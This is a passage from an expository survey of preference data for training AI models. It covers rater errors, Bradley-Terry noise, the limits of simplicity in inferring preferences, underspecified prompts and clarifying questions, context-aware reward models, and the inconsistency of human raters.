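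Votes on other pairs can also help. With random flips at 20%, no response can get more than 80% of the vote in the long run, so if some pairs reliably split 95 to 5, the flip rate can't be 20% everywhere. A third response could replace test questions if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right. Suppose B gets 68% of the vote against response C, the same share A gets against B. If no labels are flipped, the two margins add up to about 1.5 and A should get 82% against C. If 20% of labels are flipped, the true margins add up to 2.77, but the flips reduce A's share to 76%.

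That inference depends entirely on the formula. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that real comparisons need not come from hidden scores. They argue that the data encode the probability of preferring one response to another for a given prompt, whatever process produced it. An unexpected 76% might mean that raters make mistakes, or only that margins don't add up the way the formula assumes.

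### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour, faces the same difficulty. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a value to every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), but Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer knows it perfectly for every possible situation.

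Even then, every reward function R fits the behaviour π, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. So the behaviour alone doesn't rule out anything the person might want.

Such a planner is far-fetched, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler hypotheses, the usual way to deal with far-fetched ones, doesn't rule it out. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. Their argument has three steps.

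1. Any pair that fits the behaviour already contains it, since applying p to R gives π. A program for π therefore needs to be only slightly longer than the shortest program for a fitting pair.
2. A program for π needs only a few more lines to become a pair with an absurd goal. One such pair combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that always outputs π. Another gives a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. These absurd pairs are therefore always close to the simplest.
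3. Reversing the sign of every reward, and having the planner reverse it back, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few symbols. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person who pursues a goal competently from one who wants the opposite and gets everything backwards.

The argument requires a programming language in which these operations are short. Someone could design a language that encodes the true pair as a single 0, but they would need to know the true pair first.

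Each absurd pair has a counterpart in the rating example. Perhaps the raters have no preferences and pick A 68% of the time out of habit. Perhaps every rater wanted what they chose, so no label is wrong. Or perhaps B is better by a margin of 1.39 and raters record the opposite of their preference 80% of the time, which gives A a share of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. This last explanation fits the votes, though nobody believes it. Developers rule it out by assuming that raters are right more often than wrong, and *CleanRM* does so by requiring its two error rates to add up to less than 1.

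Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the simplest pairs. It would have to specify the size of every bias and explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and nobody has found a simple rule for deciding.

This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Human behaviour is complicated, so a complicated pair may still be the shortest way to generate it. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one, because they have to include a program for the behaviour. But a difference of a few symbols is a poor basis for deciding what someone wants, and the sign-reversal step doesn't depend on the conjecture.

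The theorem covers behaviour in every situation, so it also applies to retests and clarified prompts. Self-agreement of 96% is consistent with two stable readings of the prompt, but also with raters who chose at random and remembered their choice. A developer who waits a month before the retest can reasonably dismiss the second explanation, but only by relying on knowledge of human memory that the labels don't contain.

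### What restores an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Researchers responding to the theorem have tried to find assumptions that are weak enough to believe and strong enough to be useful.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues first assumed, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out the sign reversal, so they added a second assumption, either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's true goals in some of the tasks. In the rating example, these correspond to a low flip rate and to planted questions with known answers.

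Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, which moved around small grids collecting rewards. They measured what share of the maximum reward someone could earn by planning with the inferred goals. Assuming that the agents were perfectly rational gave 67% on average, and assuming they were rational apart from random noise gave 80%. Learning the agents' biases gave 90% when some goals were known, and about 85% when the agents were assumed to be near-optimal. Without either, the figure was close to zero. But learning the planner also introduced error, because the neural network only approximated real planning. For a perfectly rational agent it reached about 87%, against 98% for an exact method. They judged that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

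Another reply is to watch people make decisions under uncertainty. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the diagnosis is always certain, every sensible doctor makes the same choices and an observer learns nothing about their priorities. If the doctor starts treating patients once the probability reaches 20%, the observer can infer that the doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as unnecessary treatment. Laidlaw and Russell proved that this can work even for people who decide imperfectly, such as by ignoring some of the evidence. The observer has to know the probabilities and something about which imperfect rules the person might use.

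With preference labels, offering more than two responses can also help. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers two equally large groups with exactly opposite preferences. Every comparison between two responses comes out at 50%, as it would if all raters were indifferent. Suppose one group scores responses A, C and B at 2, 0 and −2, and the other scores them at −2, 0 and 2. If raters choose the best of the three, A and B each get 44% and C gets 12%, whereas indifferent raters would give each a third.

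They use a 2012 result from econometrics to show that one three-way choice per person can reveal the whole distribution of preferences, given enough people. The conditions include a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, sufficiently varied responses, and no link between people's preferences and the responses they see. The result also assumes that choices follow the three-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula, with no separate flips, so it doesn't identify careless raters. In a simulation with two opposite personalities, their method predicted the two groups' choices with 52% and 55% accuracy after learning from two-way choices, and 58% for both after learning from three-way choices. Training on large amounts of data with the personalities known gave 76% and 77%, so three-way choices closed only a small part of the accuracy gap.

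Some questions need information about how strongly people feel. Suppose that in the two-readings case the minority's margin is 20 instead of 4. The votes barely change, because the minority already chose B 98% of the time. But the average margin across all raters now favours B, because 31% of 20 is more than 69% of 4. Shirali and colleagues proved that this prevents any method from reliably learning from anonymous labels which response has the higher average reward. Linking two labels by the same person allows an approximate correction, and having every type of rater label every pair allows an exact one.

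The table lists what each added observation can separate and the assumption it depends on.

| Added observation | What it separates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| More raters, one vote each | None of the causes | None |
| The same raters judge the pair again | Lasting differences (reading, taste, false belief) from close calls and random mistakes | Raters don't remember their answers, and their readings are stable |
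| The prompt states the intended reading | Two readings from taste, close calls and random mistakes | The added words change nothing else |
| Planted questions with known answers, or raters of known accuracy | Random mistakes from a close call | Accuracy is the same on ordinary pairs |
| A "no preference" button | No preference from a real preference | Raters use it honestly |
| A choice among three responses | Opposed groups from indifferent raters | Choices follow the assumed formula |

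## When is the prompt to blame?

Researchers can test whether a prompt is at fault by adding the information it left out and checking whether the verdict changes. Malaviya and colleagues did this with prompts from standard benchmarks, and Pitis and colleagues did it with reward models. Both found that the missing information can matter a good deal. Even when the verdict changes, the prompt may not be to blame, because a good assistant might have guessed the information or asked for it.

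### How many prompts leave something out?

Malaviya and colleagues drew 3,580 prompts from five datasets that developers use to test language models. Most came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-4o then sorted the prompts into five types, and a prompt could belong to more than one.

| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | "What is the best team in the league?" | 18% |
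| Ambiguous | "What is a transformer?" | 2% |
| Subjective | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" | 19% |
| Open-ended | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" | 76% |
| Closed-ended | "What is the capital of France?" | 27% |

The share of prompts at fault depends on which types count as faulty. If only incomplete and ambiguous prompts count, such as a question about the best team that doesn't name the league, the share is between 18% and 20%. Adding subjective prompts could raise it to 39%. Adding open-ended ones raises it to at least 76%, but it seems odd to call those faulty. A request for a summary of recent work on mRNA has many good answers, and the user may be happy with any of them.

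A more practical test is whether knowing more about the user would help. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all judged that 1,881 of the prompts, or 53%, needed more context. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attributed just 20% and 22% of diverging pairs to underspecification, but they counted a pair only if its responses addressed different readings of the prompt.

The standard for ambiguity varies even more. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) sampled 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of real Google searches. AmbigQA's annotators had used Wikipedia to list every plausible answer, and by their standard 575 of the questions were ambiguous, with about 4.3 readings each. "Who was the president?" depends on the year, and "Who played Annie?" depends on which film the user means. Much of the gap between 2% and 58% probably comes from how hard someone looked for a second reading,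 though the two sets of prompts also differ.

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, sort underspecified questions by what is missing:

- a necessary part of the question, as in "what's the capital?" with no country
- what a word refers to, as in a question about the Giants, who could be a football or a baseball team
- the perspective or level of detail, as in when the First World War broke out, which has a political and a military answer
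- the standard of judgment, as in a request for the "best" smartwatches

The first two are usually easy to fix with a word or two. The last is closer to a matter of taste, and the user may not have a standard in mind until they see some options.

Huang and colleagues used a small language model to look for such questions in four popular question-answering benchmarks, and it flagged between 16% and 53% of the questions in each. These shares are rough, because the model agreed with existing labels only 71% of the time, and 77% on an expert-checked set. They then had a language model rewrite the flagged questions to make them clear, and a different model answer them. Scores rose by 8 to 20 points in seven of eight comparisons. GPT-4o's score on one benchmark rose from 37% to 57%. The same model did better with clearer questions, so the original wording had caused some of its failures. The gain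 is an upper bound on the effect of clearer wording, because the rewriting model had seen the correct answers.

One of the paper's examples shows how easily a prompt can be wrongly blamed. A quiz question asks who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". Gemini 2.5 Flash answered Wagner, the answer key listed Mendelssohn, and the classifier flagged the question as underspecified. But "Here Comes The Bride" is Wagner's Bridal Chorus, so the model's answer looks right and the error is more likely in the answer key.

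The instructions for rating are also a prompt, given to the rater. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) call a task ambiguous if it gives too little information to identify one interpretation, and vague if it doesn't show where to draw the line. In their example, raters decide whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may hear an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch rater may hear a slur from the Second World War. Both answers are valid, and their simulation shows that accepting only one makes a model look worse than it is. The question "Which response is better?" is vague in their sense even if the user's prompt is perfectly clear, because it doesn't tell the rater how to weigh accuracy against brevity.

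### What happens when raters see the missing context

Malaviya and colleagues wrote the missing context as follow-up questions with answers, like the one about hypertension. Language models proposed up to ten questions per prompt, each with several possible answers. GPT-4o then chose one consistent set of answers, in effect inventing a user. People who checked a sample found about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

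The experiment had three settings. In the first, neither the models writing the responses nor the raters saw the context. In the second, only the raters saw it. In the third, the models saw it too and wrote new responses. In each setting, three people judged each pair of responses to 100 prompts for three pairs of models, giving 2,700 ratings in total. Panels of five AI judges also compared the models.

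With context, AI judges agreed with one another 3 to 11 percentage points more often, and human judges 3 to 9 points more often. All six increases were statistically significant for the AI judges, but only one of the six was for the human judges. That was the 8.7-point increase in the comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Llama 3.1 405B when both models had also been given the context.

Agreement here means the average share of raters who sided with the majority, so even random votes score high. Three raters voting at random would score 75%, or about 69% if one vote in ten were a tie. The human raters scored 66% to 71% without context, which is close to random voting. Context raised their scores to between 71% and 76%, only a little above random.

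Some of the gain may also come from the procedure. People who saw the context had to mark whether each response satisfied each item before giving a verdict, and the AI judges were told to check every item. Raters who share a checklist tend to agree even if the checklist has little to do with what the user needs. A comparison group with an irrelevant checklist would show how large this effect is.

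Malaviya and colleagues report larger gains (9 to 15 points) for pairs in which one response satisfied more of the context than the other. They label these figures as human ratings, but the no-context row (68.03%, 64.00% and 73.22%) is identical to the AI judges' row in their main results. Either all the figures belong to the AI judges or the baseline is wrong. If only the baseline is wrong, the human raters' gains were between 11 and 13 points. Even then, the comparison is between a selection of easier pairs and all pairs.

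### Did context change which model won?

Context can reverse the ranking of two models, but people and AI judges changed their rankings in different settings. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model won, and the rest were ties.

| Models | Raters | No context | Only raters see context | Models and raters see context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
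| | AI judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | AI judges | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | AI judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

When only the raters see the context, the responses stay the same, so any change must come from the raters' information. Human raters kept all three rankings in this setting, but AI judges reversed two of them and turned a near tie between Claude and Llama into a lead for Llama.

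For human raters, GPT-4o overtook Gemini only when the models also received the context and wrote new responses. Gemma overtook Jamba in the same way. These reversals suggest that GPT-4o and Gemma make better use of context. They don't show that people had misjudged the original responses.

Stable rankings don't prove that the individual labels were right. Many labels could change without changing the totals, because one invented user may favour GPT-4o's response and the next may favour Gemini's. The human samples are also small. Gemini's original lead among people works out to 40 prompts to 33, which could easily be chance.

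AI judges may have reacted more strongly than people because they treated the context as a checklist. With the context, they called ties on fewer than 1% of prompts, whereas people often called more ties than they had without it. If both responses cover the context reasonably well, a person may see no reason to choose between them, but a judge that counts items can still prefer the response that covers one more.

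With context, both people and AI judges mentioned surface qualities such as style, tone and length less often in explaining their judgments, by 5 to 7 points, and mentioned content more often. This fits the idea that raters fall back on style when they can't tell what the user needs. If so, some apparent differences of taste are caused by the prompt.

Leaving context out of a prompt probably affects some users more than others. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default responses suited different kinds of user. The responses suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts, and seemed to suit Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged users better than others. Human ratings of 75 prompts correlated with the AI ratings at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income, so the income result is weak. A rater who resembles the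 users these responses suit may accept one without noticing that the prompt left anything out.

### Raters guess what the user meant

Pitis and colleagues formalize this guessing with a model in which the rater infers an intent from the prompt and then picks the response that better serves that intent, with the usual Bradley-Terry randomness.

The bound applied earlier to the coffee question covers a single user with one hidden context. But many people with different medical histories send the same question. For them the bound has a more general form:

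|average true margin − average predicted margin| ≤ Σ p(z) |m(z) − r(z)| + Σ |r(z)| |p(z) − q(z)|

Here z is a context, p(z) is its frequency among people who send the prompt, and q(z) is the frequency the reward model implicitly assigns to it. The true and predicted margins in that context are m(z) and r(z). The first sum is the error from the predicted margins within each context, and the second is the error from the assigned context frequencies.

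Suppose 40% of the people who ask about coffee have hypertension, but the reward model acts as if only 10% do. For people with hypertension, the true margin in favour of the short answer is 2 and the model predicts 1.5. For everyone else, the true and predicted margins are both −1. The true average is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, which slightly favours the short answer. The model's average is 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.75, which favours the long one. The total error is 0.95. Misjudging preferences contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and misjudging who is asking contributes 1.5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.75, nearly four fifths of the total.

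Pitis and colleagues point out that the split depends on what counts as a context. If nobody considers any contexts, the whole error is a misjudged preference. At the other extreme, if a "context" could state which response is preferred, judging the preference would be trivial and the whole error would lie in guessing the context. So nobody can use the formula to work out how much blame the prompt deserves without first deciding what a user could reasonably have been expected to mention.

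### Do reward models use context when they have it?

Supplying context helps only if the reward model uses it. To test this, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which the context alone determines the label. Each prompt has two responses and two contexts, and switching the context reverses which response is preferred. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the pizza industry. A student writing for a nutrition class should prefer the first, and a student in a business competition should prefer the second.

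GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, which contains over 20,000 examples. People judged 100 samples of each type without seeing the labels, and their judgments matched the labels at least 95% of the time. Without the context, no model can do better than chance, and every model scored close to 50%.

UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, scored 88% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 90% when given a one-sentence criterion, such as a request for verified nutritional facts. They fell to 77% and 75% when given a description of the user's situation instead. With a description, the model first has to work out what the user, such as a student in a business competition, would want. Users are more likely to mention their situation than to state a criterion, so the lower figures are probably the better guide.

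Further training on thousands of examples of this kind raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reward model based on Mistral from 87% to 98% on criteria and from 75% to 96% on situations. The same training raised its accuracy from 68% to 79% on a different dataset, where system prompts supplied the context.

Reward models sometimes ignored the context entirely. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to Chatbot Arena prompts saying that bad examples were wanted and that poor responses should score higher. A model that followed it would mostly reverse its original preferences. UltraRM still agreed with the users' original choices 72% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo agreed 39% of the time, which is better but far from a full reversal. In such cases the reward model is at fault, because the prompt contains the information it needs.

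Real preference data rarely records the context, so someone has to infer it. When GPT-4 inferred a context from a Chatbot Arena prompt and its two responses, the retrained Mistral model's accuracy rose only from 77% to 78%. When GPT-4 could also see which response the user had chosen, accuracy rose to 91%, which is unsurprising because a context written with that knowledge can give the answer away. The one-point gain without that knowledge suggests that inferring the context is much harder than using it.

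A user's other choices may be a better source of missing context. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label the dataset as each of those users would. With no profile, the retrained model matched 53% of the labels. This rose to 64% with a profile inferred from two of the user's choices, 76% with one inferred from 32 choices, and 80% with the true profile. The simulated users were perfectly consistent in their outlook, so inferring a real person's profile would probably take more choices. But the result suggests that a developer who links labels by the same person can sometimes fill in what the prompt omitted.

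### Should the model have asked?

An assistant that can't guess the context can ask for it. Whether it should depends on how much the answer would improve the response. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as

expected value of the best response after hearing the answer − value of the best response now

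Suppose the long coffee answer is worth 10 to a healthy person and 0 to someone with hypertension, while the short one is worth 7 to everyone. If 40% of askers have hypertension, the long answer is worth 6 on average, so an assistant that doesn't ask should give the short one, worth 7. If it asks first, it can give the long answer to the healthy 60% and the short one to the rest, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8, a gain of 1.8. If only 2% of askers have hypertension, asking raises the average by just 0.14, from 9.8 to 9.94, which is probably not worth the interruption.

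If a clarifying question would have been worth the user's trouble to answer, it is reasonable to blame the policy model for not asking, even though the prompt was incomplete. If not, the model made a sensible guess and the user was unlucky. This is hard to judge in practice because the model has to predict the value of information it doesn't have.

Models have tended not to ask clarifying questions when a prompt is ambiguous. Su and Cardie gave ten models the AmbigQA questions, and even on the ambiguous ones, no model asked for clarification much more than 5% of the time. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. That overstates how well they could tell, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. The newest model in the study was GPT-4.1, though, and Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*,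 observe that assistants now ask clarifying questions increasingly often.

Preference labels may have discouraged models from asking clarifying questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters prefer a complete answer based on a guess to a question that hasn't yet helped anyone. They tested labelling the first responses only after a simulated user had answered the clarifying question and the model had given its final answer. The label then favors the first response that led to the right result. If a question and a direct answer do equally well, the direct answer is preferred, so the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

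Compared with ordinary labelling, this made the models 4 to 5 points better at matching the answers that different users wanted and about 3 points better at deciding when to ask a clarifying question. The gains are modest and the users were simulated, but the results support the suspicion that some clarifying questions get low ratings because they are rated too early, not because the user or the policy model is at fault.

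Simply telling a model to ask for clarification doesn't work well. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models prompted this way either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. To decide when to ask, *CLAIM* (2026) collects answers to the same prompt from several different models, groups them by meaning, and treats a wide spread as a sign that the prompt is unclear. But answers can also vary because the question is hard and some of the models are wrong, so this method can blame the prompt for the models' mistakes.

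Asking good questions takes skill, and Pranav M R and colleagues found that a small model could be trained to do it better. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The model could ask a simulated user one question per hidden detail before writing its own description. It recovered 28% of the hidden details before training and 78% afterwards. Without asking questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so training had improved its questions rather than its guesses. When 76 people used the two versions to recreate a target image, the trained version brought them closer to the target, with fewer questions and in less time.

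When the trained models could choose how many questions to ask the simulated user, they still tended to stop too soon and recovered 7 to 13 points less. Their questions were also over 20 words longer than before training, so they take more effort to answer.

Users often can't supply the context without being asked, which is another reason not to blame them too quickly. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave 388 people five minutes to convey their preferences about news articles, the ethics of stealing bread, or the rules for a valid email address. A model often predicted their later choices better from their answers to GPT-4's questions than from a prompt they had written themselves. Participants said that answering the questions took less effort than writing a prompt and raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

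However, clarifying questions can make users' ratings less reliable. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half of them answered two clarifying questions first. Some responses broke a requirement the participant was given, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the limit was one. People who answered questions were more satisfied, and they spent an average of 55 seconds reading the response, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, while the others accepted 39%.

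People who had been asked clarifying questions also accepted more of the correct responses, 76% against 61%. The gap between correct and faulty responses was about the same in both groups (24 and 22 points), so the questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any response without making them much worse at telling good from bad. But they accepted 60% of responses with faults in the areas the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% of responses with faults elsewhere, perhaps because being asked about installation made them assume that the assistant had dealt with it. An approval given after a clarifying question may therefore be weaker evidence of quality than one given without it.

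### Should a good assistant cope with ordinary vagueness?

Almost every request leaves something out, and people manage anyway. A waiter who hears "a coffee, please" doesn't ask about the temperature. One view is therefore that calling a prompt underspecified often excuses a model's lack of common sense, and that the response deserves its low rating.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on both sides in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They studied the instructions that developers write for applications, using three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) with 20 plausible requirements each. They wrote prompts that stated only some of the requirements, then checked whether the models met the unstated ones.

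In 41% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for formatting requirements (71%) and lowest for requirements that apply only in certain situations (23%). A travel assistant might open with a summary without being told to, but fail to warn about the weather. Since models can infer so much, it is fair to expect them to follow widely shared conventions. On average, though, leaving a requirement out of the prompt made the models 23 percentage points less likely to meet it.

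Model updates can show when the prompt and the model share the blame. Between its May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. The prompts hadn't changed, so the update caused the decline. But asking for skimmable text would probably have prevented some of it, since large declines were about half as common for requirements stated in the prompt.

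When a prompt leaves something out, who is to blame depends on what information the user and the model each had. A user shouldn't have to ask for readable text, so a low rating for an unreadable answer correctly labels a bad response. But a model has no information about a user's blood pressure unless someone mentions it, so a low rating for failing to account for it is weak evidence of how the response would serve other people. The model is also at fault if the condition is common or serious enough to justify one short question.

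Users and developers can't avoid the problem by stating everything either, because a longer prompt can replace an omission by the user with a mistake by the model. As Yang and colleagues added requirements to a prompt, the models followed each one less reliably, and performance dropped by as much as 19%.

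## When is the rater mistaken, and when merely in the minority?

A rater can give a surprising label even when the prompt leaves nothing out. Suppose the user asking about coffee says that they are healthy and drink two cups a day. Four of five raters prefer the long answer, and one prefers the short one. The fifth rater may have slipped, by misreading a sentence or pressing the wrong button. They may have thought a true claim about antioxidants was false and had no way to check it. They may have had no preference and picked an answer because the form required one. Or they may have understood both answers and decided that most of the long one was padding.

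A slip or a false belief is a rater error, while an objection to padding is legitimate disagreement. A choice made without a preference is neither. The rater had no opinion to misreport, but a developer who trains on the choice treats it as an opinion. A four-to-one vote against the rater could result from any of these. It also doesn't show that the majority is right, because all four may have trusted the same false sentence.

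### Raters who contradict themselves

A rater with a settled opinion should give the same response similar scores on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues checked for this consistency in two datasets. In PRISM, people from 75 countries scored chatbots' responses out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, also out of 100. The researchers found pairs of similar items rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

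Some of the contradictions are hard to defend. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and a 0 to much the same request in different technical language.

The totals are less convincing than the examples. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other 70, the rater may have liked one response better. The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Its 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of the seven. A careful rater should score the prompts in those four pairs differently, and in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations, the rater did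 so in the expected direction. If we count only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction, 78 observations remain, or 12% of the 673.

A robustness check makes the PRISM rate even less certain. It uses the same similarity threshold but a different pool of 43,933 pairs, 55% of which are inconsistent. If most of those pairs also involve different responses to one prompt, the high rate is to be expected.

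For a cleaner test, Ghafouri and colleagues took 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No underlying preference | 25 (57%) | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| A preference constructed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
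| Misreading or confusion about the task | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

A preference label can reflect a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The term comes from research on political opinion. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart, which suggested that they had no opinion to report.

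The 57% applies only to ratings that had already contradicted each other, so, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't estimate how many ratings have no preference behind them. The greeting's three scores alone would make three of the 44 pairs. The researchers also relied on their own interpretations to assign causes. They called a case a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't think of a preference someone might have about the content, so unsurprisingly all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like were classed that way. They also put an accurate explanation of geocaching rules in that class because one person scored it 89 and 15, but a slip or a temporary false belief about the rules would produce the same scores.

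Scoring responses out of 100 also requires more precision than choosing between them. Someone can lower a response's score from 87 to 54 and still prefer it to the alternative. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a more direct test, in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. The responses were to their own ChatGPT queries, so they were well placed to know what they wanted. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

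Some of the remaining 32% may have been changes to "about the same" rather than reversals. The samples (46 strong preferences and 29 slight ones) are too small to establish that strong preferences are more stable than slight ones, although that seems likely. Still, if people change their minds this often about answers to their own questions, a single dissenting label from a paid annotator is weak evidence of a considered minority view.

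People may be more consistent when they describe responses than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they judged pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, their scores for overall similarity changed by a third of a point on average, though there were only 24 repeated judgments.

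### Were they just not paying attention?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the explanation that inconsistent raters have opinions and are merely careless. The inconsistencies, they say, persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items, and vary with wording and content, which random carelessness wouldn't explain.

PluriHarms gives this second reply some support. Only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24% for the two reactor requests. Someone clicking at random would contradict themselves on both pairs. But a hurried reader is more likely to misunderstand a technical request than a simple question, so the difference doesn't completely rule out carelessness.

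The researchers also found that age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, and that raters did not divide neatly into a reliable group and an unreliable one. This makes it unlikely that a few bad workers caused the problem, but ordinary people may all be careless some of the time.

### Are consistent raters more often right?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If those raters' labels were mistakes, this would be a strong argument for removing them. But the result uses a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't require anyone to rate the same item twice. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

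inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected if the same number of that rater's scores were picked at random

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within the theme as in general. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the others, and the ratio correlated with the average harm score at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive.

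However, the limits of the scale could produce the same pattern. Suppose a theme has five prompts of increasing seriousness. A strict rater scores all five at 100, while a second rater gives them 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100. Each rater scores the other harmful themes as they score this one. Half of the prompts they rate are harmless ones from other themes, and both give these 0. The strict rater's ratio is 0, because all their scores within the theme are at the top of the scale. The second rater's ratio is about 0.4, and their average score is lower. The second rater therefore looks less consistent and more permissive, even though they ordered the prompts sensibly and never contradicted themselves. Dividing by each rater's overall variance corrects for people who use only a narrow part of the scale, but not for this. Filtering by the ratio could therefore remove people who draw finer distinctions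 or hold a more lenient view.

The 18.6% also needs to be compared with the result of removing a random half of the raters. In simulated panels of five, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of raters took part, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. Since using either half changes some verdicts, part of the effect probably comes from having different people on the panel, and the comparison would show how large that part is.

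A consistent rater can still be wrong, because a retest doesn't detect a false belief that the rater continues to hold. It also doesn't show when raters define "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues accept both points and treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a valid preference. It may not even be necessary, because a rater can reasonably choose either response when the two are close.

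Repeating some items is still worthwhile for finding raters whose answers are close to random. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### Asking raters to judge their own reasons

A retest shows whether a rater would give the same label again, but not whether they would defend it. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a three-step procedure for finding out whether they would. The task was natural language inference, in which people read a premise and decide whether a second statement is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or left open (neutral).

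1. Four annotators label the same 500 items. They may give an item more than one label, and they write a one-sentence reason for each label they give.
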